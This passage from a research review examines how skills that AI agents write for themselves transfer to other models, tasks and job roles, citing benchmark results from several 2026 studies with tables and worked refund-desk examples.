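The widest set of comparisons comes from *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026), a Google Research method in which an agent writes its own skills. The agent starts with no skills and attempts practice tasks. A second agent reads records of those attempts and adds what it learns to a permanent collection of notes, the wiki. A third uses the wiki to propose one new skill or one change to an existing skill. The harness keeps the proposal only if it raises the score on a separate set of tasks, and the cycle repeats up to eight times.

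Tang and colleagues then gave the finished skills to other models. They put the full text into each model's prompt, so a failure to find the right skill couldn't affect the results. Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.6-27B and Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash wrote the skills (4B and 27B mean 4 billion and 27 billion parameters). Each score is an average over three separate runs of the whole skill-writing process.

In OfficeQA, one of the benchmarks, the agent answers questions about historical Treasury bulletins by searching long files of text and tables. Qwen-3.5-4B's score fell from 30.2% to 28.5% when it used skills it had written itself. With those same skills, Qwen-3.6-27B's score rose from 42.1% to 52.9%, almost as high as the 53.7% it reached with its own. The skills described a search in several steps. In the logs, the smaller model tended to lose track of the steps among the long documents and go back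 to its usual way of reading, while the larger model carried them out, which may explain the difference.

The small model's drop was only about three of the 172 questions, so it is safer to say that the skills didn't help it. The larger model's gain of about 19 questions is more solid. But the ability to follow a long procedure can't fully explain the difference, because Gemini-3.5-Flash and Google's open model Gemma-4-31B gained nothing from the small model's OfficeQA skills, even though both scored higher than Qwen-3.6-27B without skills.

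The spreadsheet tasks gave a much clearer case of negative transfer. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model completed.

| Model using the skills | No skills | Skills from Qwen-3.5-4B | Skills from Qwen-3.6-27B | Skills from Gemini-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 14.6 | 21.1 | 33.0 | 23.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 24.3 | 25.0 | 50.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 40.8 | 40.6 | 81.7 | 76.0 |
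| Gemma-4-31B | 48.3 | 37.1 | 72.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 50.5 | 18.1 | 63.4 | 76.6 |

The small model's skills helped the small model, made little difference to the two larger Qwen models, and hurt the two models that performed best without skills. Gemini solved about 91 fewer of the 280 tasks with the skills, a drop far too large to be chance.

In each task, the agent gets a workbook, a request and a range of cells to fill in, and it works by running commands. Qwen-3.5-4B's code often failed to run, so its skills included many workarounds, such as writing Python as single-line commands and following fixed rules for converting text. The skills also split the inspection of a workbook into many small checks.

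Suppose a user asks Gemini to add up each customer's refunds and put the totals in column F. Without the small model's skills, Gemini might write one script that reads the sheet, groups the rows by customer, fills in the column and saves the file. With them, it might run a series of short commands, such as one to list the sheets, another to read the headings and a third to check how the amounts are stored. Each command uses one of the agent's limited number of turns. In the real logs, Tang and colleagues found that the skills kept Gemini from writing complete scripts and that the extra checks could use up its turns before it finished. It isn't possible to tell from the logs how much each problem contributed. That would require deleting the single-line rule, or allowing Gemini more turns, and running the tasks again.

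Across the five benchmarks, a model using skills that another model had written beat its own score without skills in 49 of 56 combinations. Only three of the seven losses were larger than 2 points. The two largest came from the small model's spreadsheet skills. In the third, Qwen-3.5-4B lost 4.8 points on OfficeQA when using skills written by Qwen-3.6-27B.

However, the skills that Qwen-3.5-4B wrote for multiple-choice mathematics questions helped Gemma and Gemini more than they helped Qwen. They raised Gemma's score from 33.9% to 73.1%, Gemini's from 33.0% to 67.5%, and Qwen's own from 29.1% to 49.7%. The models answered these questions without tools, so there was less reason for the skills to include workarounds for failing code.

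### Why two models follow the same text differently

A written procedure never covers everything, so the model that uses it has to fill the gaps with its own default behavior. The next table lists the main ways this can go wrong, with made-up examples from the refund desk.

| Source of the difference | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Workarounds for the writer's own weaknesses | "Issue one refund per command", because the writer's longer scripts used to fail | Found in logs of the spreadsheet tasks |
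| Steps the reader can't carry out reliably | A search through five long policy documents | Suggested by logs of the OfficeQA tasks |
| Literalness | Told to "always check the policy", one model checks once per customer and another once per item | Case studies and a developer's advice to customers |
| Tools the reader lacks | The skill calls a search tool that the new harness doesn't provide | Seen with models' own habits, not yet with inherited skills |
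| Steps the writer took by default and left out | The skill never mentions confirming that the money was sent, because the writer always did | Conjecture |
| Vague terms | "Escalate large refunds", where one model takes $100 as large and another $1,000 | Conjecture |

Some of the evidence on how literally models follow instructions comes from *SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of jobs that repeat the same kind of tool use many times. In its case studies, stronger models used saved procedures when these helped, while weaker ones followed the prompt more rigidly and applied procedures the job didn't need.

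Developers also change how literally their models take instructions. In its April 2025 prompting guide for GPT-4.1, OpenAI told customers that the model followed instructions more literally than its predecessors, which had inferred more freely what users meant. It said existing prompts might need changes. A text skill is a saved prompt, so it might need changes too.

The evidence on missing tools is indirect. In the Harness-Bench tests, a Qwen model kept calling file tools that its harness didn't have. A skill that recorded such calls would presumably pass the problem on.

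The steps a writer leaves out of a procedure are like the facts missing from Llama's notes, but harder to detect. A program can check whether a note contains an account number, but nobody has a list of the things a model does without being told.

The same text can affect models differently even when they have no tools and only one reply in which to complete a task. Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, tested models under a single-reply limit as part of AFTER, their benchmark of 382 workplace tasks. On infrastructure tasks, a set of skills written by a language model raised GPT-5.4's share of fully completed tasks from 50.0% to 56.3%, but lowered GPT-5.4 Mini's from 60.0% to 48.7%. The drop is probably overstated, because the smaller model's score without skills was 10 points above the larger model's and may have been high by chance.

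*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 238 records of agents at work by the main way stored experience had affected each run. Among the agents with a skill, the main effect was to steady the procedure in 65.7% of cases, for example by fixing the order of steps or adding a check, and to supply a missing fact in only 4.5%. This may be why it matters so much which model is given the skill, since a fixed routine helps only a model whose own routine is worse, while any model that lacks a fact can benefit from learning it.

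### Skills that travelled well

Several groups report broad transfer, and the gains can be very large. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvoSkills*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write skills for the 85 tasks of SkillsBench, which cover fields such as finance, robotics and office work. For each task, Opus drafted a skill and used it. A separate Opus session, which could not see the skill, wrote tests for the result, and Opus revised the skill until its output passed them. Opus then received only a pass or fail result from the benchmark's real tests, up to five times per task.

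With these skills, Opus's success rate rose from 30.6% to 71.1%. Six other models gained between 35 and 44 percentage points. Mistral Large 3, for example, went from 4.9% to 43.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 10.4% to 54.5%. Five of the six ran in a different harness from Opus, so the skills also helped outside the original harness. GPT-5.2 reached 65.0% with Opus's skills and 69.8% with its own, a difference of about four tasks.

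However, the six models attempted the same tasks that Opus had developed the skills for, and Opus had known from the real tests when it had succeeded. As with the swapped banking notes, the result doesn't show that the skills would help with a new task.

*SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on that point because it used separate tasks for writing skills and for testing them. GPT-4o collected successful episodes, grouped the parts that followed the same pattern, and turned each pattern into a short program. In ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores, one pattern is a search: go to a place, open it if it opens, look for the object, repeat until the object turns up, and take it. A model using the program has to supply only the details, such as which object to find.

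Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o's programs, unchanged, to five other models. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 54.5% to 98.5%, higher than GPT-4o's score without the programs. The other four reached between 91.0% and 98.5%. On the simulated websites of WebArena, Qwen3.5-4B gained the most, from 10.1% to 18.7%, while GPT-4o mini stayed at 18.0%. None of the five did worse on either benchmark.

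They argue that code transfers better than text because a model interprets a text skill anew each time, whereas a program always runs the same way. Their results are consistent with this but don't test it. When GPT-4o used the household procedures as text instead of code, its success rate fell only from 99.3% to 97.0%, or about three of the 134 tasks. GPT-4o was reading procedures it had written itself, so the comparison can't show whether another model would have misread them. The method also needs an environment where the same actions reliably have the same effects, and few customers at a refund desk are that predictable.

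Code can also fail on input that a model would handle. In one case from Chen and colleagues, a saved function returned an empty field for a rare dog breed, and the function that had called it crashed. With GPT-5.2, letting saved functions call one another lowered the success rate from 90% to 79%.

In a small test of transfer, Claude, Gemini, GLM and MiniMax models each wrote functions while solving eight difficult tasks, and each model then received every set. All four models solved all eight tasks with Claude's functions, using 54 to 81% fewer tokens than without any functions. With MiniMax's functions, the change in token use ranged from a 48% increase to an 18% decrease. The savings also depended on which model used the functions. Gemini's functions reduced Claude's token use by 69.2% but Gemini's own by only 14.8%. Eight tasks are too few to say much about success, especially as three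 of the four models already solved at least three-quarters of the difficult tasks without saved functions. The differences in token use are large enough to take more seriously.

All these groups were presenting their own method or benchmark, and showing that skills work for every model would help promote that work. This is a reason to give extra weight to tests on new tasks and to losses that researchers report with their own methods, as Tang and colleagues did with the spreadsheets.

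### Revising a skill for the model that will use it

A company could also keep an inherited skill but adjust it to the new model. *SKILLREVISE* (2026) tested a method for this. GPT-5.5 writes a first version of a skill, and an agent tries it on a task. If the agent fails, GPT-5.5 identifies which part of the skill caused the failure and which parts to keep, then rewrites it. It can do this up to three times.

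The next table covers 57 tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved with this method. It shows how many of these tasks four other models solved without a skill, with the skill GPT-5.5 had finished for its own use, and with a skill revised in response to their own failures.

| Model | No skill | Skill finished for GPT-5.5 | Skill revised for this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 | 33 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 | 27 | 38 |
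| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 19 | 33 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 6 | 11 | 26 |

GPT-5.5's skills helped all four models, though Kimi's gain of three tasks could be chance. Skills revised for each model helped all four more. GPT-5.5 also wrote the revisions, so their advantage can't come from a model working better with its own style of writing. The revisions seem to have helped because they addressed each model's own mistakes.

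The comparison exaggerates that advantage, however. A model with a revised skill had up to four attempts at each task, one with the first version and one after each revision, and a success on any of them counted. It had only one attempt with the skill finished for GPT-5.5. Some of the extra successes probably came from the repeated attempts. Removing this bias would require running each finished skill once more from the start.

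Unrevised skills were riskier. On 70 difficult software tasks, the first versions of skills written by GPT-5.5 raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's successes from 23 to 28 but lowered Claude Opus 4.7's from 32 to 23. Up to three rounds of revision brought Opus back to 31, still no better than its 32 without a skill. Each figure comes from a single run, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Revision also adds to token costs. When GPT-5.5 revised skills for its own use on 86 SkillsBench tasks, with a limit of three rounds, the extra attempts used about 57,000 tokens per task. A limit of one round gave two-thirds of the improvement using 42% of those tokens. The method always ends by choosing some version of the skill, even if the agent would do better without one. On at least two of the 86 tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded with no skill and failed with the version the method chose. A company that tests an old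 skill on a new model should therefore also test the model without the skill.

### From one task to another

A skill can also fail when the model stays the same and the task changes. In *Break It Down, Pass It On*, Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on long tasks from three benchmarks of simulated apps, office documents and data analysis. Each model wrote skills as it worked and used them on later tasks, so no skill passed from one model to another.

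The researchers compared two ways of dividing up experience. In one, the agent wrote a single skill for each whole task. In the other, it split the task into subtasks and wrote a skill for each. At the refund desk, a whole-task skill might describe how to look up a wedding order, check the policy on personalised goods, refund part of the price to a gift card and write an apology. Very few later requests would need that exact combination. A skill that covers only the gift card refund could help with many more requests.

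Whole-task skills lowered the average success rate by 1.2 points when stored as text and by 4.1 points when stored as code. Subtask skills raised it by 1.9 points as text and 0.5 as code. Some individual effects were much larger. In AppWorld, the simulated suite of apps, the open model GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 27.3% of the time without memory, 17.0% with whole-task skills stored as text, and 1.0% with them stored as code. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 68.1% to 52.3% with whole-task skills stored as code, but rose from 68.3% to 77.5% with subtask skills stored as code.

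The agents that wrote subtask skills also had an extra step for planning and another for summarising. To check that the skills themselves mattered, Feng and colleagues gave them to the agents without those steps. These agents did better with the subtask skills than with their own whole-task skills on all three benchmarks.

The poor results for code seem to contradict those of Guo and colleagues, whose programs helped nearly every model. The most likely explanation is that Guo and colleagues drew on more experience for each program, since code written from a single episode greatly reduced performance in both studies. Feng and colleagues had the agent write each skill from a single task or subtask, and their system discarded code that failed to load or nearly duplicated another skill. Guo and colleagues built each program from a pattern that recurred in many successful episodes, then tested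 it on further tasks. When they wrote skills from one episode at a time, without first grouping the episodes, they got 43 overlapping skills instead of five, and GPT-4o's success rate in ALFWorld fell from 99.3% to 53.0%, well below the 96.3% it achieved without any skills.

Feng and colleagues also propose a way to judge a collection of skills before using it. They score how closely each skill matches real tasks and how evenly its relevance is spread across them, then multiply the two scores. A skill that fits one task perfectly and no others scores low on evenness, while vague advice that fits every task slightly scores low on closeness. The product predicted success, though neither score did alone. The calculation needs only the skills and descriptions of the tasks, so it would be an easy first check. However, it can't detect a workaround that the new model doesn't need.

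### From one job to another

People in different jobs may use the same kind of skill for different purposes. The tasks in AFTER cover six roles, including project manager, data scientist and software engineer, and Belikova and colleagues used them to test what happens when a skill moves between roles. In their example, a project manager mostly needs a PDF skill to produce summaries for executives, while a data scientist needs it to extract data.

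When an agent improved the skill on project management tasks, its score on other tasks of that kind rose by 11.7 points. Doing the same with data science tasks raised its score there by 6.2 points. Using either version for the other job lowered the score by 4.8 to 7.5 points. One possible reason is that a procedure for picking out a report's main findings would discard most of the rows in its tables, which the data scientist wanted. The test covered one skill and two roles, so it shows only that such losses can happen.

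Skills built from varied experience seem to transfer better between models. In another test, Belikova and colleagues compared skills built from a single model's episodes with skills built from a mixture of several models' episodes. Skills from the mixture scored 73.1% across models, compared with 36.0 to 59.4% for skills from one model. A workaround that only one model needs is less likely to end up in the skills when the other models' episodes don't contain it. If the mixture also included more episodes in total, part of the gain could come from the additional experience.

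Belikova and colleagues compared five systems that write skills, using PDF, spreadsheet and presentation tasks. Three did better with varied experience than with narrow experience, and two did slightly worse. Hermes, one of the three, lowered the score on new tasks by 1.4 points with narrow experience but raised it by 18.0 points with varied experience. Scores on practised tasks can be misleading. With narrow experience, EvoSkill, one of the two that did worse with variety, gained 14.9 points on the tasks it had practised but lost 2.7 on new ones.

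Skills built from weaker models' episodes transferred better than those built from stronger models' episodes. Belikova and colleagues suggest that imperfect attempts contain useful information. There must be a limit to this, because Jiang and colleagues found that skills built only from failed attempts made agents do worse than having no skill, while skills built only from successes helped. Both results held for both of their agents on all three benchmarks. A weak model that sometimes succeeds may provide a useful mixture of successes and failures.

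A company could avoid the loss from moving skills between roles by keeping a separate version of each skill for each job, but its agents would then have to choose among many similar documents. When Jiang and colleagues increased the number of available skills from 5 to 100, 3.3% of the skills agents used were the right ones for the task, down from 29.6%. The agents' success rate stayed about the same, partly because a related skill could still help. That might not hold for a library full of near-copies, where the closest match to a data scientist's request could be the project manager's version.
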